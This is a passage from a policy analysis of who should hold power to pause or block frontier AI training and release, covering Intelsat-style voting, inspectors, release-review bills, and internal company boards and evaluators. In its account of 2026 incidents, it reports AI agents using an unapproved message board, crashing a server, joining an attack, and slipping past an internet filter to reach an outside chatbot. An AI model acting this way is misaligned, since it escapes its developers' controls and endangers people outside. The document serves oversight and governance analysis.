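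Dividing the weights would not stop a first training run. Chips need the weights in usable form while they train or run a model, and the data centre's operator might copy them then unless the hardware prevented it. The method is more useful once the model is in storage, because the project would need the founders to unlock it before improving it with more reinforcement learning. This would give the founders some influence over later training.

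### How far the original Intelsat supports the plan

Intelsat shows that a dominant country can quickly agree to share some control. The United States passed the law committing it to a global satellite system in August 1962, and Intelsat's first agreement was ready for signature two years later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this speed partly to the small number of countries negotiating and partly to the agreement being temporary. Allies accepted terms that favoured the United States because they expected to renegotiate them from a stronger position.

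The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required members to aim for unanimity. If they failed, a simple majority decided most questions, but 14 listed matters needed support from members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, so a listed decision needed 72.6%. The other members had 39.9% between them and could not pass any decision without American support.

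Intelsat's list included more decisions about the work itself than MacAskill's does. It covered the type of satellite system, major budget categories, contract approvals and launches. A new training run is probably the nearest AI equivalent of a new satellite system, both in cost and in its effect on later work. In this respect, the precedent supports adding training to MacAskill's list.

The allies' real influence is harder to judge. Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. The allies may have won concessions before the vote, or seen little point in opposing a member whose consent was always necessary. The American company COMSAT cast the US votes and also managed the system. Richard Colino, who worked there, recalled that it had an "absolute veto on all decisions" (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Richard Colino*, 1985). In another interview for the project,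 Abbott Washburn called the early organisation "very much a creature of the United States".

The allies gained more control under agreements that took effect in 1973, which capped the American vote at 40% and under which COMSAT began to hand over management. MacAskill's draft also provides for a renegotiation, but it could come as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat's smaller members could safely wait because satellites did not make the United States independent of them. AGI might make the United States independent of its allies, and the later renegotiation would then be worth much less.

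Another difference favours the allies. The United States could have built satellites without them, whereas its AI companies rely on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. (MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.) Some allies could therefore make a serious threat to withhold supplies before they sign. But the United States would also have more reason to keep control of AI than it had with satellites. Armed forces could build separate satellite networks and leave the commercial one to Intelsat, whereas the military uses of a general-purpose AI model would be much harder to separate from the civilian ones.

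### Inspectors who can pause a run

Another way to keep a veto narrow is to limit the reasons for using it. In one design, specialist inspectors from a government or an international body would watch every training run above a compute threshold. They could pause a run at any time if they saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal for permission to continue.

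Suppose Alder starts its run under this system. The inspectors receive a fixed share of its computing budget to test the model at several stages. Halfway through, the model becomes good at breaking into computer networks, and the inspectors find that the training machines can reach the internet. They order a pause. Alder disconnects the machines and appeals with evidence that the model can no longer reach the internet, and the run resumes.

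This is a veto in the strict sense, since the run continues if the inspectors do nothing. It also covers training, which MacAskill's list omits, and the inspectors have an actual model to test. The inspectors can act without a committee vote, so disagreement between governments cannot delay the first response.

The test "dangerous relative to the precautions" is vague until somebody writes down which abilities require which precautions, and the design relies on technical standards that mostly did not exist when its author proposed it. Until they exist, an appeal would come down to one expert's judgement against another's. The inspectors should also understand frontier AI but have no past or present conflict of interest with the company they inspect, which may leave few candidates. Appeals would have to be fast, because a mistaken pause could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. The design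 also includes a higher threshold that would ban the very largest runs by default, which goes well beyond a narrow veto.

### A board inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. Under her plan, an act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts legal authority over two main decisions: whether to train a large model at a new compute threshold, and whether to use an internally deployed model for specified kinds of research. MacAskill's list either omits these decisions or leaves them unclear.

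The staff would have to present a safety case before training, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. The board would vote again before later stages of training, internal deployment, and any expansion of the model's access to new systems. It would judge only technical safety, while other officials would decide how to use AI against foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two questions overlap, because fear of falling behind could make the board accept more risk.

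Technical staff could also stop a run in an emergency. A designated colleague, kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them, would carry out the instruction. The staff might have an hour to justify the pause to the project's internal reviewers and a few more hours to take a credible concern to the board. Longer pauses would require more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision if the problem was still unresolved. Staff could therefore react quickly, but a junior employee could not stop the project for months. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could use the system for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

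The plan also shows why a veto over a short list of decisions can still have a large effect. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that when developers are ready to train very advanced models, they may not yet be able to make a convincing safety case, and that pauses are therefore likely to be necessary. A board with authority over only two decisions could then hold up the whole project for years. Whether that delay is a defect depends on how dangerous the models are, but a government that agreed to the list because it was short might not have expected it.

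### Deadlock and vote trading

A strict voting rule can leave members unable to decide anything. Forethought's review of voting structures cites a survey in which people working at international organisations linked consensus rules to poorer problem-solving. The survey measured perceptions rather than results, but a project whose members disagree about the risks of AI could plausibly have the same difficulty.

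The consequences of a failed vote would vary across the items on MacAskill's list. If members cannot agree to release a model's weights, the weights stay secret, which is the cautious outcome, but if they cannot agree on enforcement, a country that has broken the rules goes unpunished. The United States, with its 52%, could block enforcement against its own conduct by itself. A treaty therefore needs to state what happens after a failed vote on each kind of decision, because one general rule would be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

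Intelsat's partial remedy was a deadline. After 60 days without agreement on certain matters, the extra support a decision needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the United States could go ahead with their help even if every European member objected. The lower figure applied only to Intelsat's first phases, up to initial global coverage. An AI project could use a similar deadline for choosing a contractor. It would be a poor rule for releasing weights, which can't be undone, because the country that wanted the release would only have to wait.

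Members could also trade their votes. The United States would need five other founders for a major decision, and its simple majority would let it offer plenty in return. It could approve a country's own large training run in exchange for that country's support on deployment. The founder test makes such a bargain harder because five governments must agree, but the other four Five Eyes countries already have close ties with Washington. If they agreed, the United States would need to persuade only one of the semiconductor countries. Requiring written safety grounds and published reasons would make such trades easier to detect. MacAskill's draft requires neither, so a government could change its vote without claiming that the model had become safer.

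## Testing finished models and blocking their release instead

Several AI companies and members of Congress have proposed leaving developers free to train large models and having outsiders examine the finished models. Some of these proposals require release approval, meaning that a developer needs a favourable review before it may offer a model to users. Others require a test but let the developer release the model even if it does badly.

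### Why supporters would wait for the finished model

A reviewer can test a finished model by giving it hacking tasks, asking it for help with a dangerous virus and trying to get round its safeguards, rather than predicting its abilities from a plan. The developer can repeat the tests and dispute the findings, so a decision to block a release is easier to defend than a decision to block a training run based on a forecast.

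Reviewing only finished models should also delay fewer projects, because developers never release some of the models they train. While Alder, the invented company, waits for permission to release a model, it can use its chips for other work, whereas they might stand idle if it were waiting for permission to train. Alder would still lose sales during the review, and it would have spent its whole training budget on a model it might not be able to sell. Supporters of release reviews could reply that this gives Alder a good reason to build in safeguards from the start.

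In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that lawmakers who write rules before they understand a danger tend to miss it. He writes that when Anthropic's voluntary safety policy set fixed requirements for future models, unimportant items were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. The 95% figure is his impression. Anthropic therefore supported only disclosure laws in 2025. Amodei changed his position in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that frontier models already posed serious cyber risks.

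Modest rules have also done better in legislatures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while bills closer to existing industry practice became law. Those laws require disclosure, so requiring approval before release would still be a large step beyond them.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's framework

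Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Both he and *Certified Safe* base their proposals on the FAA, but his would not require approval before training.

A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could act only on those four grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

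Amodei thinks governments may later need stricter measures, perhaps relatively soon, because the most powerful systems might then resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and threaten humanity as a whole. He would not adopt those measures yet, because he thinks lawmakers should deal with the dangers emerging now and prepare to respond faster to new ones. But he also complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. If he is right, a law that covers only today's dangers may stay in force long after it becomes inadequate. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the stricter powers into the first statute and specifying what would activate them.

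The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models in the four areas and publish a summary of the results with each major release, as well as a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the most capable models and the unredacted reports and publish its own review.

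On the power to block, the framework is more tentative than the essay. It presents a range of options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter one. Under the main option, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
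- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Several optional safeguards would limit favouritism. The agency might have to ask a court for these remedies instead of imposing them itself, with temporary orders available if a catastrophe was imminent. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It also could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk, so an official could not punish a disfavoured company by declaring its model dangerous. However, if a lenient evaluator approved a dangerous model, the agency could not intervene unless it could show that the evaluator was unsuitable or had been rushed.

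The framework also allows a company to release a model before the evaluator finishes its review. Suppose Alder meets the size thresholds and releases its model in March. It publishes its test results on the same day, but its next full risk report is not due until June. The evaluator reviews that report and finds the model too dangerous. The agency can then go to court, but customers have already had the model for months. To get the aircraft-style certification that Amodei describes, lawmakers would have to require the evaluator to finish its review before release.

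### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, according to TechCentral, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive or autonomous behaviour.

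Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the United States. The rules would cover all frontier models, from any country, but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that comparable international bodies in finance worked because members who broke the rules faced real penalties. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

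Thirty days is long enough to run automated tests and have experts attack the safeguards, but probably too short for a laboratory trial with human beginners. A developer could run the slower trials before the 30 days begin, but the body would then depend on the developer's results to answer some of the most important questions.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published a federal framework in early June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation. Under the framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate every covered model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation result.

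Khan concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. More staff would prevent missed deadlines, but a developer could still release a model that had done badly in testing. The developer would also face pressure from liability for severe harms, since a court might count a poor test result against it. Khan notes that this liability is a single principle in the framework, and others would have to turn it into a workable standard.

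She also finds that several key tests do not exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. This weakens any system of release review, including Amodei's, because two of his four areas are loss of control and automated research. Examiners can test a finished model's hacking skills more convincingly than they can show that it will stay under control.

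### Three bills in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed private examiner, called an "independent verification organisation". The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The examiner would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was adequate.

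These organisations could not stop a release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, they would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the attorney general. Violations of the safety-framework and reporting rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. A court might therefore stop a release that broke the company's safety framework, but only after an attorney general had sued.

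The draft also set an unusual standard. A model's risk was acceptable if the expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, future medical advances against a small chance of many deaths. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a company that predicted enormous benefits could justify a very high risk.

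The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, limits the verification duty to the largest companies. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that the duty would apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Verifiers would judge whether a company's framework controlled catastrophic risk, including from the company's internal use of the model. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the emergency power to stop a model.

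The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

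A developer that complied could release its model whatever the tests found, and the bill does not specify whether it must wait for the results. The main purpose is to gather evidence, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. Companies that have taken steps to start a training run would also have to take part, so the department could learn about a project early, but it would have no power to stop it.

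| Proposal | Trigger | Examiner | Who decides on release | Does a refusal bind? | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus revenue or spending | Independent evaluator or government agency | The developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | Yes, if lawmakers adopt a blocking option | In risk reports; the power to block is unclear |
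| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier-class model | The standards body | The developer at first, the body later | Only in the later, mandatory stage | No, the review concerns release |
| OpenAI's framework | Threshold not defined | CAISI | The developer | No | Not by the pre-release test |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Licensed private organisation | The developer, unless a court intervenes | Only through a court | In the developer's safety framework |
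| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10²⁶ operations; verification for the largest firms | Licensed private organisation | The developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes | Yes, in an emergency | Yes |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | The developer, once it takes part | No test result blocks release | The department can demand information, but cannot stop internal use |

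### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

None of the three bills had become law by December 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as of June 2026, after the Senate referred it to a committee. Obernolte and Trahan split most of their draft into 11 bills, and Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but the bill's text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends will lapse.

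Meanwhile, support for a binding power was growing. Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models and argued that third-party audits were not enough. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

The Trump administration had already reversed a release another way, through export controls. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later, TechCentral reports. The administration also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for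 Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme.

The episode shows that a government can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its developer's computers. It also shows why Amodei wants written limits. Anthropic said that less capable rival models could do the same things, and his rule on equal treatment would have let the company raise that point in court. But a new release law would not remove the export-control power unless Congress also limited that power.

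A government cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters and keep using them after the developer withdraws the original. Testing of these models therefore has to come before release.

### Harm before release

The main objection to all these proposals is that theft, internal use or an escape like the one at OpenAI can cause serious damage before a model is released. This is also the argument for deciding before training. Two of Amodei's four risk areas, loss of control and automated research, are likely to appear inside the developer first, so blocking release would come too late for both.

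The wording of some bills makes this problem worse. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, and the Great American AI Act draft has a similar definition. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems a company offers to others and exclude incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied.

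Supporters of release review can answer part of the objection with separate rules on security. Anthropic's framework would require companies to protect their weights and training systems against outsiders and their own staff, hire people to attack those defences, and tell the government what types of weakness the attacks reveal. Such rules would reduce the risk of theft without letting an official control training. They would do less to stop a developer from using a dangerous model itself.

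A fuller answer is to extend the review to internal deployment. But there may be no single day on which internal deployment begins, because developers run checkpoints throughout training to test them. A law could instead depend on what the company lets the model do. For example, Alder might be free to test its model on isolated machines but need clearance before letting the model change the code that Alder uses to train its successor.

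That rule would cover much of the danger that release review misses, but it would also bring back some of the burden on developers. Companies would resist a delay in internal use more strongly than a delay in release, because it would slow their next model rather than hold up sales. For the same reason, the reviewer would need to work much faster than a 30-day schedule allows.

By November 2026, Amodei had accepted part of the objection and revised his proposals to require companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. The findings would not bind a company, but an outside examiner could later compare its predictions with the finished model. If the predictions were repeatedly wrong, a government would have grounds to demand a say before the next run.

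## Leaving the power to stop with bodies inside the companies

As long as no outside body can stop a training run, the developer decides whether to stop it. Some people in government and industry would keep it that way and rely on company boards, committees and auditors. President Trump takes this view. When he presented a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

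### The case for internal checks

Employees know more than outsiders about what a model is doing because they can read its logs while it trains and know which safeguards are switched on. Even companies that invite outsiders in acknowledge this advantage. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

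Insiders can also act faster. A manager can halt a run within hours, whereas a review board needs time to receive and read a file. A company can set up an internal check without waiting for a new law and change it when the technology changes. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* similarly argues that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a good test of this argument, and they count against it. The following chronology comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI's agents began using an unapproved internal message board on 12 May. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4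 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

OpenAI's staff therefore knew about the suspicious activity for two weeks, during which they could have ended the test, but they misjudged how serious it was. They also lacked some information that insiders are supposed to have, because OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these evaluations. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but the staff's access and ability to act quickly did not prevent it.

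### Stopping a project and choosing directors

Some internal bodies can stop a project themselves, while others can only appoint directors. Suppose that Alder, the invented company, discovers that a model in training can reach the internet. A committee with the power to stop projects can order a halt the same day. A body that only appoints directors must persuade the existing ones to act, or replace them and hope that the new directors give the order, and the run might be over by then.

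OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the first kind of power, at least over releases. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024 and gave it the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that oversees the business, under agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated. Fortune (2025) reports that the four-person committee can halt releases it finds unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said its concerns ranged from existential risks to everyday safety problems with widely used products.

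It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its remit includes the safety of model development, and it has the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", which could reasonably include starting a dangerous run. But public descriptions of its power to halt refer to releases, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contractual wording that would settle the question.

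The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had objected. OpenAI has not disclosed why the committee wanted the delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether it prevented a serious danger or asked for a few more days of testing.

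Its independence is limited too. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to add a second. So most of the people who would have to back a refusal also help run the business that would bear the cost.

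Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the second kind of power. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who all served as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it over time gives a group of experts the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced in 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of its seven-member board.

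The trustees can also advise the board and the company's leaders. Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust don't mention any power for the trustees to halt a run themselves. They could still have considerable influence, because a board majority can give orders to the chief executive. But the directors decide whether to halt a run, and they may legally balance the public interest against the stockholders' financial interests.

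The former Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly, had a power closer to the committee's. Each company needed its approval before deploying OpenAI's most capable models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, without that approval. Microsoft first denied the report and then confirmed it. The board had the authority to block a release, but it depended on both companies to submit their releases for approval.

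### The OpenAI board's reversal in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

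This episode, which opponents of internal checks often cite, is only indirect evidence about a power to stop training. The directors did not try to halt a model, and they gave the staff little explanation. Employees are much less likely to resign over a two-week delay than over the loss of their chief executive. If anything, the episode shows the weakness of relying on appointments and dismissals. A board whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive can use that power only in a crisis, and the board needs the support of employees and investors who may lose a great deal of money.

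### Anthropic's changed pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. A press release from Senator Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes this promise and similar ones from OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would continue and set the pace for everyone.

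That argument is reasonable, but it also shows the weakness of a voluntary pledge. Anthropic wrote the promise, judged whether it still made sense, and removed it, all without needing anyone else's consent. Any commitment is harder to justify when keeping it means giving up more. Anthropic's reasoning is also a good argument for a rule that binds its rivals too, because a company does not fall behind if its rivals must stop when it does.

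OpenAI still pledges to halt development, but in a document that is hard to enforce. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it violates the second document, but Not For Private Gain found that the pledge to halt development appears only in the first.

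### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI described its August decisions in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's later, broader pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

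| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning |
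| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | No fixed end date |

The companies announced these decisions as their own, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust ordered any of them. OpenAI did give its committee oversight of the Hugging Face investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier containment failures.

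The August pauses at OpenAI had two causes, the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The second cause counts in favour of internal rules, because the company acted on a warning about a model it had not yet released. Less reassuringly, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. It had not yet updated its framework to specify the safeguards a critical model needs when it made the classification. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising those safeguards when it should already have had them. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated its tests, restricted the model's network access and added monitoring before it continued.

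OpenAI's decisions in September are better evidence that internal checks can work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused much more of its work, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Those decisions probably cost OpenAI money, and the chatbot incident did much less damage than the July attack.

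The pauses also came after months of public criticism, while members of Congress were investigating the company, so pausing had political benefits as well as drawbacks. California later sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company put growth ahead of safety. If he can prove this, the pauses were exceptions and the company usually continued.

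The pauses therefore show that managers will interrupt valuable work after a failure that alarms them, but not that anyone inside a company can stop a run its managers want to continue. The closest example is the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested, but those affected releases rather than training runs, and according to Kolter the managers did not object.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

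On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work within a company and have much the same access as its employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. One reason for embedding them is that a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

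Anthropic moved first. By 15 October, it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

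Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

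OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints and monitoring records.
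- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports his conclusion, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a release review would miss those models.

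Neither company has announced terms that let an evaluator halt a run. Evaluators can investigate, warn the company and, within limits, tell the public. At OpenAI they have one route to a body with some power to order a halt, because Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would go further. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers have all agreed in advance to pause if any model fails, so no company would have to stop alone.

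Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

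### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI jointly committed to outside assessment in the accord of 29 September. The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee make sure the company fixes any problems.

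The auditor reports but does not act, so only the committee could plausibly stop a run, and the accord does not expressly give it that power. According to National Law Review, the accord also includes no penalties, names no auditors and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. A company could meet every commitment and still continue a run that its auditor considered dangerous, as long as its own committee was satisfied.

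The third layer had begun to operate by December, as the OpenAI and METR arrangements show, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its evaluators. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" through legislation. A law based on the four layers would make the audits compulsory, but Congress would have to add a power to halt training.

### Share offerings and computing contracts

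Pausing may become harder as the companies take on more financial obligations. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could raise more than $100 billion. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams that draws on press reports, the company has computing commitments of at least $518 billion over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. Even if it stopped all training, Anthropic would still owe roughly $414 billion, or about $800 million a week if the payments are spread evenly.

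This incentive depends on what the company stops. If it pauses one training run, it can use the chips to serve customers or to train something safer, and it loses little. If it also stops serving its most capable models, it loses revenue while the bills continue. Fixed contracts therefore give companies a reason to prefer short, narrow pauses to long, general ones. The article proposes a federal power to pause training, which no such contract could override.

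Public shareholders would also add pressure against a long pause. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches as inherent to staying at the frontier, so a long pause would go against what investors expected when they bought their shares. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports plans to give Amodei and his co-founders shares with extra votes. These would help the founders resist investors who opposed a pause, but could also help them resist investors who wanted one.

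OpenAI's directors have stronger legal protection, because the restructuring agreements require them to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. But OpenAI was reportedly planning its own offering for 2027 or sooner, and in September Not For Private Gain was still asking it to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights would survive.

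## The case against any outside veto

Some opponents of an outside veto also think that companies should not police themselves. They want outsiders to inspect the largest developers and report what they find. Others, including President Trump, object to almost any rule that would slow American AI development. The main objections are that a body with a veto would have too much power and too little knowledge, that reviews would protect established companies, and that delay would help China.

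### Scope and political power

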